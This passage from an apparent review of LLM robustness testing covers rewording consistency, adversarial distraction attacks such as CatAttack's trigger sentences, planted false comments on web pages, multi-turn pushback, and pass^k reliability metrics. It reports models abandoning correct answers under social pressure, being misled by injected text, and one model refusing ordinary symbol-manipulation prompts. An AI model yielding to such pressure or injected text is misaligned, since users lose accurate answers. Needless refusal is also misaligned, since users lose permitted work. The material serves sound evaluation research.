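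| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average gap | Theorems right in every wording (%) | Known theorems lost to a rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4 | 0.069 | 82 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 0.070 | 82 | 8.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 0.076 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0 | 0.084 | 80 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.3 | 0.087 | 78 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0 | 0.088 | 78 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 0.107 | 74 | 10.6 |
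| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 0.135 | 66 | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 0.194 | 50 | 35.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 10 points less accurate than DeepSeek V3, but its share of theorems answered correctly in every wording was 32 points lower. Most of that larger difference comes from compounding the accuracy difference over seven wordings. A model that is right 96.4% of the time, independently on each wording, would get all seven right for 77% of theorems, while a model at 86% would do so for only 35%. Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the theorems and found that accuracy alone predicted a difference of about 40 points, more than the 32 they observed. Wrong answers tend to fall on the same theorems, so more theorems have none than if the errors were spread at random.

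The last column allows for this by taking only the theorems that a model answers correctly in the original wording and counting how many the model gets wrong in at least one audited rewording. For most models, the researchers took eight answers to each version at temperature 0.7 and counted only rewordings that the model got wrong at least three-quarters of the time. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, answered each version once, so their figures include some chance failures. Haiku's rate was clearly higher than every other model's, but the sample was too small to rank the models with rates between 8% and 18%.

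All 50 theorems in the set are true, so a model could look stable just by favouring TRUE. The researchers therefore wrote a subtly false version of each theorem and reworded those too. Claude Sonnet rejected 86% of the false statements in every wording and accepted 74% of the true ones in every wording. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 82% and 50%. Rewording mostly made the models reject true statements that they accepted in other wordings.

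The kind of rewording also affects which model looks more robust. Sonnet failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, but GPT-4o did worse than Sonnet on unpacked definitions. However, 16.7% could be as few as two mistakes in twelve questions, and Sonnet's failure rate on the full set of 103 theorems was half as high.

### Harder theorems

Across the nine models, more accurate models had smaller average gaps (correlation −0.965), but Thomas and Thomas describe this as a consequence of the formula. When a model is right nearly all the time, p is 1 for most theorems, so the gaps for those theorems must be zero.

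They repeated the test on 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. The average gap rose from 0.101 to 0.222, and the correlation weakened to −0.415, which is not significant with nine models. The formula roughly predicts this too. A model that is right on 30% of a theorem's wordings has the same gap as one that is right on 70%, so extra accuracy widens the gap below 50% and narrows it above 50%.

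The two reasoning models had the smallest gaps on the harder theorems, 0.173 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.176 for o4-mini, followed by DeepSeek V3 at 0.199. The reasoning models had no such advantage on the easier theorems. Thomas and Thomas suggest that working through a hard statement makes a model less sensitive to its wording. This is plausible, but there were only two reasoning models, and the other models had to answer within 20 tokens. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of having room to reason, but not whether reasoning training adds to it.

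### Stable answers can be wrong

A model that rejects a true theorem in every wording also has a gap of zero. *JOR-Bench* (2026) found a similar case by testing models on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, with each problem in both English and Japanese. On one set of problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had high agreement between the two languages, mostly because it got 76% of the problems wrong in both.

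A model can also have similar accuracy in two languages while solving largely different problems in each. On a harder set, Swallow-32B solved 19% of the problems in both Japanese and English, 30% only in Japanese and 23% only in English, so its overall accuracy was about 49% in Japanese and 42% in English. Testers therefore need to report how many problems a model solves in every version, as well as how often its results agree.

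Stability can still help to predict which answers are right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question alone and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. Before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, they add that many tourists visited an ancient castle that weekend. They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, and calculate cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

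C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0, when the two sets have the same mix of answers, to 1. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The researchers tested 16 models on six benchmarks and another ten models on one of those benchmarks. The table shows how well C3 and two other measures separated right answers from wrong ones on three of the benchmarks, measured by AUROC averaged over the 16 models.

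| Benchmark | C3 | Agreement between repeated answers | Agreement between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 was the best of the three on each benchmark, though on statistics it was only a little better than chance. When a model consistently gives a wrong answer, adding a sentence about tourists is no more likely to change it than to change a right one. C3 can also be near 1 when a model is plainly unsure, because a model that splits its answers evenly between two options may do so with or without the extra sentence. For that reason, C3 is more useful alongside ordinary agreement than in place of it.

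### Checking the variants

FormInv's faulty connectives and the baskets that changed value show how easily a rewording can change the right answer. How often this happens depends on who writes the variants and how much freedom they have. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) starts from 12 to 18 handwritten problems and allows only a fixed list of changes, such as adding an irrelevant number or a sentence that suggests a tempting shortcut.

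Li counts a mismatch with the answer key as a model error only if the new prompt keeps the original task, the software extracted the model's actual final answer, and that answer is wrong. In the last experiment, 26 mismatches came from only 13 different prompts. Reviewers confirmed errors on 12 of these prompts and rejected the other because of the format of a yes-or-no answer. So when changes to the prompts were tightly limited, nearly all the mismatches were real errors, but counting each mismatch separately would have about doubled the number of errors found.

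Comparing models, as FormInv does, is a way to find suspect variants with little effort. Thomas and Thomas applied their check to MathCheck, an existing benchmark of reworded school problems, using four models. It flagged four of 129 groups. Without those groups, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth, though it trailed the third-placed model by the equivalent of only one group.

The check can flag valid rewordings and miss faulty ones. In one flagged group, the rewording had replaced "0.5 hours" with "30 minutes", and all four models failed to convert the units. From that description, the rewording may have been valid and the models may have all made the same mistake. Reading some of the groups by hand also revealed faulty rewordings that the check had missed because the models gave the intended answer anyway. One had changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly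 means five times as old. As with suspect answer keys, people should make the final decision about whether a rewording is valid.

### When a drop is evidence of memorisation

A model that has memorised 190 as the answer to the kiwi problem will fail when new numbers make the answer 176. Memorisation would therefore lower scores on the variants, but harder numbers or bad luck could too. Testers can rule out bad luck by using many variants and comparing each original question with its own variants. To check whether the variants are harder, they can test people, or models trained before the original questions came out. If those groups do equally well on both sets, harder variants are an unlikely explanation for the drop.

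What a result shows about memorisation also depends on how the problem was changed. New names leave the answer at 190, so a model that had memorised it could still get the problem right, and stable accuracy doesn't rule out memorisation. The irrelevant clause about small kiwis also leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that simply recited 190 would still be correct. A drop in accuracy after adding the clause suggests that it misled the model, but is only weak evidence about whether the model had seen the question before.

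The clearest evidence would be a model that answers 190 to the version whose answer is 176, since an arithmetic slip would rarely produce exactly 190. Without such cases, testers have to rule out other causes. Długosz and colleagues did this for their eight models by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that weak calculation was the cause. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities first, so it had probably been mixing up what each number referred to.

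Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. Larger numbers did not account for these two models' drops, which appeared only with GSM8K's standard worked examples and disappeared when the researchers reworded those examples. The familiar text may have triggered a memorised way of answering, but the models could also just be sensitive to the prompt's format.

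If accuracy doesn't drop on new versions of the questions, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the originals, because it may have memorised a question and also be able to solve it. The GSM-Symbolic variants have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them too, and testers who want a clean comparison should fill the templates with fresh values. The choice of originals can also hide a drop. If testers pick questions because models failed them, as Humanity's Last Exam did, some of those failures were bad luck, so accuracy on new versions will tend to rise even if nothing else has changed.

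## CatAttack and repeated challenges: inputs chosen to cause errors

GSM-Symbolic adds irrelevant clauses to questions and FormInv rewords them to measure how much accuracy a model loses on average. Adversarial tests measure the loss from changes chosen because they cause errors. CatAttack, from March 2025, added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. A study from February 2026 challenged the models' correct answers eight times in a row without changing the questions.

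### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a tester then tries three distracting sentences on every question. Each sentence turns ten right answers into wrong ones, so average accuracy with a sentence added is 70%. If all three spoil the same ten answers, an attacker who can choose the sentence gains nothing from the choice. If they spoil different answers, the attacker can make the model fail 30 questions that it would otherwise get right. Two measures show the difference:

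accuracy under attack = questions answered correctly both without an attack and under every attack ÷ all questions

attack success rate = questions answered correctly without an attack but wrongly under at least one ÷ questions answered correctly without an attack

If the sentences cause errors on the same problems, accuracy under attack is 70% and the attack success rate is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. If they cause errors on different problems, accuracy under attack falls to 50% and the attack success rate rises to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

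Some studies use other denominators. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided successful attacks by all tasks, including those the model would have failed anyway, and counted an attack as successful only if the model chose the attacker's answer. They tested four models that make quick decisions without written reasoning. On one of their artificial web pages, the model had to say whether A was greater than B, given that A was 2 and B was 3. The attacker could add a comment that gave a false answer, or one that gave the numbers a false meaning, such as that A stood for −2 and B for −3. On tasks with arithmetic expressions, each kind of comment worked against Jev 1.13 a little less than half the time, but at least one of the two worked on 79% of tasks. Across all models and tasks, at least one worked 81% of the time, even though the models were right on 91% of clean pages.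 The attacks also raised the expected calibration error from under 3 points to about 36.

Deliberately chosen distractions can do far more harm than random ones. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80% on 11 benchmarks with clean prompts, 74% with random documents added, and 57% with "hard negatives", texts that look relevant but don't help. (These are ordinary averages. The paper's own, which give low scores extra weight, fall from 78% to 48%.) On AIME problems, however, hard negatives did slightly less damage than random documents.

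### How CatAttack found its sentences

Attacks that use one text to cause errors on many inputs are older than reasoning models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), researchers used access to one model's internals to find short strings of tokens that caused errors when added to any input. The strings also worked on other models.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for such texts in mathematics. Reasoning models write long responses, so a search with thousands of attempts is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the texts they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

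CatAttack started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong. For each of the rest, GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after the problem, V3 answered, and another model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times. This produced wrong answers on 574 of the 1,618 problems, or 35%.

R1 then failed 114 of those 574 altered problems. When the researchers checked these failures by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was really wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors. From the successful attacks, they picked three sentences that fit any problem:

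- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The question about 175 is a different kind of distraction, because it suggests an answer, and the answer is nearly always wrong.

### The effect on errors and length

Rajeev and colleagues added each sentence to 225 problems and ran every version six times. The table shows the models' error rates with each sentence added, divided by their error rates on the plain problems. This assumes that the paper numbers the sentences in the same order throughout. The distilled model is a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

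| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The paper's main result is in the last column, where R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%. But this column counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail instead of one. A model that errs at random on 1.5% of its answers would fail at least one of three runs without the added sentences 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the distilled model gives 8.2%, slightly more than its 8.0% error rate under attack. These estimates would be lower if the models tended to fail on the same problems each time, so the sentences may have had some effect, but the tripling is not good evidence for it.

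The figures for single sentences are fairer comparisons. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, or about three more errors in 225 problems. The cat fact apparently had no effect on R1, although the researchers write in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

One problem asked for the length of a triangle's side, and R1 correctly found 61 in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, R1 calculated 94, found a contradiction, and finally chose 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. That response took 16,420 tokens.

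Longer responses use more compute even when they are right. With a sentence added to the problem, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the plain problem, and 16% were more than twice as long. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26% and 10%. Response length also varies between runs of the same plain problem, and the comparison doesn't account for this, so the added sentences' effect on length is uncertain.

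The later conference version covered more models. According to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*, the attack raised the odds of a wrong answer by up to 700%, depending on the model.

### Distractions and newer models

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) was the closest thing to a replication in 2026, but it used different distractions. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate economics problems and added an irrelevant passage to each, typically 37 words long. Akimitsu made the passages look relevant but did not search for ones that caused errors. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, with and without a request for an explanation. The passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

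This is a much larger loss than CatAttack's, and chance is an unlikely cause because both versions were run repeatedly. The finding depends on the passages being irrelevant, which some of GSM-Symbolic's clauses may not have been. Outsiders can't easily check the passages because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data.

Reasoning did seem to help in *QMFOL* (2026), which adds up to 20 distracting rules to logic problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning off, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with high reasoning effort. CatAttack's measure, the ratio of error rates, would lead to the opposite conclusion. Errors rose by a factor of 1.4 with reasoning off and 1.9 with high effort, because even a small increase can nearly double a very low error rate. Testers should report the error rates with and without the distracting text, as well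 as the ratio.

An average can also hide a large drop on one kind of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed changes to the text of AIME problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8% on average, but it dropped to 65% when the text ran in a vertical snake pattern. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, largely because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals lower accuracy under attack, but they don't mislead anyone the way wrong answers do.

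### Eight rounds of pushback

A user can also try to cause an error by questioning a right answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models, when asked "Are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether newer reasoning models keep their right answers when challenged. They gave nine models 700 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent eight challenges without evidence in the same conversation.

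Initial accuracy is the share of first answers that were right. Follow-up accuracy is the share of right answers over the eight later rounds, counting only questions that the model first got right. The third measure gives early rounds more weight:

position-weighted consistency = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

Here s is 1 for a right answer in that round and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers keep γ below ½, so an early error lowers the score more than all possible later errors combined. The last two columns of the table, which correspond to the attack success rate and accuracy under attack, come from their counts of conversations in which the model's answer did or didn't flip.

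| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Follow-up accuracy (%) | Position-weighted consistency | First right, then wrong at least once (%) | Right in every round (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7 | 98.5 | 1.795 | 4.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6 | 98.9 | 1.780 | 5.7 | 77.9 |
| Grok-3 | 85.3 | 97.7 | 1.772 | 6.5 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 1.766 | 13.2 | 71.4 |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 1.797 | 14.2 | 79.3 |
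| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4 | 96.5 | 1.755 | 16.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9 | 95.0 | 1.746 | 20.3 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9 | 89.9 | 1.727 | 40.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 1.675 | 52.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1 | 91.3 | 1.693 | not reported | not reported |

Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack. For most models, follow-up accuracy was higher than initial accuracy, but follow-up accuracy leaves out every question that the model first got wrong. The difference therefore can't support Li and colleagues' view that the models used later rounds to correct their errors.

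All of the nine models except Claude 4.5 had significantly higher position-weighted consistency than GPT-4o, though DeepSeek R1 only barely did. GPT-4o was the only baseline, and it is older and differs from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made them more consistent.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), gives better evidence because it compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off. Qwen3-32B abandoned 12% of its right answers with reasoning and 30% without. In about half of the first flips with reasoning on, the written reasoning still reached the right answer, but the model then gave a different one. For instance, after a single "Are you sure?", it worked out again that the answer was C but replied D.

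### Self-doubt and social conformity

In the February study, Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five types. Two of these, self-doubt and social conformity, made up half of the failures. Four of the five types depend mainly on which message came before the flip.

| Type of failure | Messages | Failures | Failures per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?"; a request to think again | 338 | 169 |
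| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Emotional susceptibility | A complaint about feeling misled; an insult | 278 | 139 |
| Social conformity | A claim to expertise; a claim that most people disagree; false agreement on a wrong answer | 337 | 112 |

The fifth type, reasoning fatigue, covers 239 cases in which a model kept changing its answer or gave in near the end. Self-doubt and social conformity account for 61% of the other failures, which is about what we would expect if all eight messages were equally effective, because these two types cover five of the eight (62.5%). Per message, social conformity was the least common type.

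The models also had different weaknesses. The claim that most people disagree worked especially well on Claude 4.5, while 44 of Grok-4.1's 101 failures followed a suggested wrong answer. The order of the messages may have affected these differences. Grok-4.1's follow-up accuracy dropped from 98% to 92% in the sixth round and was back at 98% by the eighth. A dip this sharp would be unlikely if every question had its own random order, so each model may have received the messages in the same order for every question.

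### Why the confidence defence failed

In earlier work on ordinary models, telling a model how confident it had been helped it keep its correct answers. The method calculates confidence from the token probabilities of the model's answer and adds the figure, such as 97%, to the conversation, so it remains in the model's input in later rounds, after the user has objected.

Li and colleagues found that the defence did not help reasoning models. GPT-5.1's follow-up accuracy was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% with it, and 98.9% when they inserted random confidence figures. These differences are too small to support their conclusion that random figures work better than real ones. In their main test, GPT-5.1 had also scored 98.9% without the defence, so two undefended results differed by 0.4 points, as much as the supposed gain from adding random figures. An accuracy of 98.5% also left little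 room for improvement.

Their explanation for the failure is more convincing. The confidence figures averaged 93.5% with a standard deviation of only 4.4 points, and their AUROC was 0.57, close to chance. ConfidenceBench and similar tests find the same overconfidence in stated confidence, whereas these figures came from token probabilities. Showing the model about 94% beside every answer gives it little help in deciding which ones to defend. The figures were weakly related to flips. The model abandoned 9.3% of answers in the lowest-confidence third and 6.2% in the highest-confidence third, a difference of only about six answers.

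### The rerun control

Some right answers would change without any attack. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, it will fail 10% of the questions it first got right when a tester simply asks them again. A flip rate of 15% under attack then includes only about 5 points of attack effect:

attack effect = flip rate under attack − flip rate when simply asked again

The tester has to measure the second rate because accuracy alone doesn't determine it. If the model always got the same 10% of questions wrong, none of its right answers would change on a rerun, and the attack would account for the whole 15%.

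The control must also give the model as many chances to fail as the attack does. A model with a 1% chance of error in each round would fail at least once in eight neutral rounds on 7.7% of questions, more than GPT-5.1 or GPT-OSS did under attack. CatAttack's search allowed up to 20 attempts per problem. If V3 made random errors on 2% of its answers, 20 plain reruns would produce at least one error on 33% of the problems, nearly as many as the search did. The real figure would be lower if V3's errors were concentrated on a few problems, but only running the control would show how much lower.

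CatAttack makes this correction for single sentences, using ten plain runs of each problem, but not for its combined figure. The February study doesn't make it. GPT-4o faced the same challenges as the other models, so comparing them with it shows which were steadier, but not how many of their answers would have changed anyway. Pushback probably affected Claude 4.5, whose follow-up accuracy fell from 95% to 82% between the second and third rounds, a drop too large to be chance, but the steadiest models' flips could all be random.

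*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) runs the control within a conversation by taking one answer from a model and replaying the conversation with and without a line of pushback. Across 11 leading models, the effect was several times larger on questions where the model was already close to changing its answer. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions they otherwise answered with certainty.

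*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that one model may flip less often than another only because its first answer started with a larger lead over the alternative. It therefore compares flip rates among questions with similar leads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model still answers correctly after the options are swapped. This removes many lucky guesses, though a model can still guess right twice.

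A low flip rate isn't always good, since a model that never changes its answers would score perfectly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) adds a second test, in which the model starts with a wrong answer and receives relevant evidence. A reliable model should keep its right answers when challenged without evidence and correct its wrong ones when given good evidence.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

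A fixed set of attacks can reveal some of a model's vulnerabilities but can't rule out others. Accuracy under attack can only fall or stay the same as testers add more attacks, because a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every attack. GPT-OSS's 84% is therefore an upper limit on how well it would do against someone free to write other messages.

An adaptive attacker chooses each message based on the model's previous answer. Someone who noticed that Grok-4.1 tends to accept suggested answers could keep suggesting them and invent an argument for each. Li and colleagues use a fixed set of eight messages, only two of which name a wrong answer, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. Model rankings may also differ under other attacks. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models' rankings under an opposing opinion were almost unrelated to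 their rankings under a bare challenge.

CatAttack adapted its attacks only to V3 and then tested the finished attacks on R1, so its results don't measure how often a search aimed directly at R1 would succeed.

Fixed attacks also become less useful after publication, because developers can train a model to ignore the known sentences without making it more robust to new ones. *Seirênes* (2026) describes training a model with distractions that change as it improves, then testing it on other kinds of distraction.

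Even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because a stronger attacker or more attempts might find further errors. Its result is hard to interpret unless the tester states how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew about the model and the correct answer, and how often the model failed in the same number of reruns without an attack.

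## Humanity's First Exam: answering easy questions correctly every time

A model can also fail without any attack, on a question it usually gets right. These failures are a particular problem on easy questions, because users have little reason to check the answers. Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer easy questions correctly on every run. When Kelly and colleagues at Google launched it on 24 November 2026, the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single answers, but only 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to get 16 related answers right.

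### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from a collection of social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They wrote 321 new questions of similar kinds, which they call seeds. Each seed tests one skill, such as counting objects, sorting a list or following an instruction about format. It also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. The five ranged from the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

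The researchers then wrote four variants of each seed by changing the names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. A variant's correct answer could differ from the seed's. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, and they dropped six seeds for which they couldn't write four such variants. That left 315 families of five questions.

Four people tried each seed without calculators, search engines or AI. The researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three people solved and removed the other 64. They then audited the remaining families and removed 115 for ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Finally, they dropped one variant from each family, which left 136 families of four questions, 544 in total. The audit rejected 46% of the families that people had found solvable, so even short,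 simple questions are hard to write without faults.

The questions in 79 of the families include an image. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another family shows words with letters in several colours. The seed question asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, every vowel and the second consonant. Finding the second consonant takes an extra step, so the four questions may not be equally hard.

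Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without search or other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses against the reference answers. The researchers published 28 of the families and keep the rest private.

### From six runs to pass^4

Researchers evaluating code generation already reported coverage (pass@k), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for customer service, where every customer needs the right result. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of its retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

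If GPT-4o had been 61% likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its actual score was much higher because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

To estimate the two measures for one question, a tester runs the model n times and counts the c runs that are right:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five of six runs right. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, five leave out the wrong run, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. Every group of four contains a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. The table shows all possible results for one question.

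| Right runs out of six | Accuracy (%) | pass^4 (%) | pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 33 | 100 |
| 4 | 67 | 7 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 0 | 93 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power overestimates consistency. If a model has a true 5/6 chance of answering correctly on each run, its chance of four right answers in a row is 48%. Over many sets of six runs, the formula averages 48%, while the fourth power of the observed accuracy averages 57%.

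Pass^k falls when accuracy falls, so it doesn't measure consistency alone. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, therefore also reports pass^k divided by accuracy. This ratio is 1 for a model that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, even if it succeeds on only a few. It is 0.4 for a question answered correctly in five of six runs.

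### The family score

Kelly and colleagues extend pass^4 to a family by multiplying the results for its four questions:

family score = pass^4 of question 1 × pass^4 of question 2 × pass^4 of question 3 × pass^4 of question 4

The family score estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions four times. A model that gets one of the 24 runs wrong scores one third. If it gets one run wrong on each question, it scores about 1%, although its accuracy is still 83%. If it always fails one question and always solves the other three, it scores zero.

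The researchers compare the family score with a family version of pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. Nearly all models scored close to 100% on family pass@4, so their gap is almost the same as 100% minus their family score.

### The results

The table gives each model's results at the highest reasoning effort tested, averaged over all the questions or families.

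| Model | Accuracy (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 97.8 | 93.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 76.6 |
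| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 96.6 | 91.8 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 95.6 | 88.4 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 90.9 | 75.8 | 44.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
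| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top models' family scores have margins of error of four to six points, so the order of the second to fifth models is uncertain.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points less accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, but its family score was 29.4 points lower. The gap widens mostly because, as Kelly and colleagues say, one failure among 16 answers fails the whole set. If each model's errors had fallen at random across all its answers, the family scores would have been about 70% for Astra and 23% for Opus, a difference of 47 points. The real scores are higher and closer together because errors tend to recur on the same questions.

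The researchers conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. But a model gets full credit for a family on this measure even if it fails one of the four questions on every run. The results for single questions suggest something different, at least for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by less than half a point, so it nearly always either solved a question on every run or failed it on every run. Its errors came mostly from about 11 questions it almost never got right. Across the 18 models, about half of the loss in family score came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

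### Images and extra reasoning

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The share is high partly because about 58% of the questions include an image, but models also did worse on those questions. The nine models with the highest family scores got 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

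Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the tested models, sorted the wrong answers by cause. When the researchers repeated the sorting with Gemini 4 Carbon, the two judges chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed nearly the same share of errors to vision. They agreed less about near misses (answers that were off by one or had a single wrong element), which one judge found in 40% of cases and the other in 32%.

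People showed the opposite pattern. On the 315 original seeds, they were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%). In the final exam, the models were right on 83% of the visual seeds and 98% of the mathematical ones. The two sets of seeds differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, people's sense of which questions are easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

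Extra reasoning helped far more with mathematics and symbols than with vision. The table shows some models' family scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low effort (%) | Mathematics and symbols, highest effort (%) | Vision, low effort (%) | Vision, highest effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
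| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.1 | 47.9 |

A model that reasons for longer can catch a mistake in sorting a list because it can reread the list in the text. If it has misread an image, more reasoning may build on the mistake. The pattern had exceptions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 20 points on vision, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14. With only 51 visual families, differences of a few points mean little.

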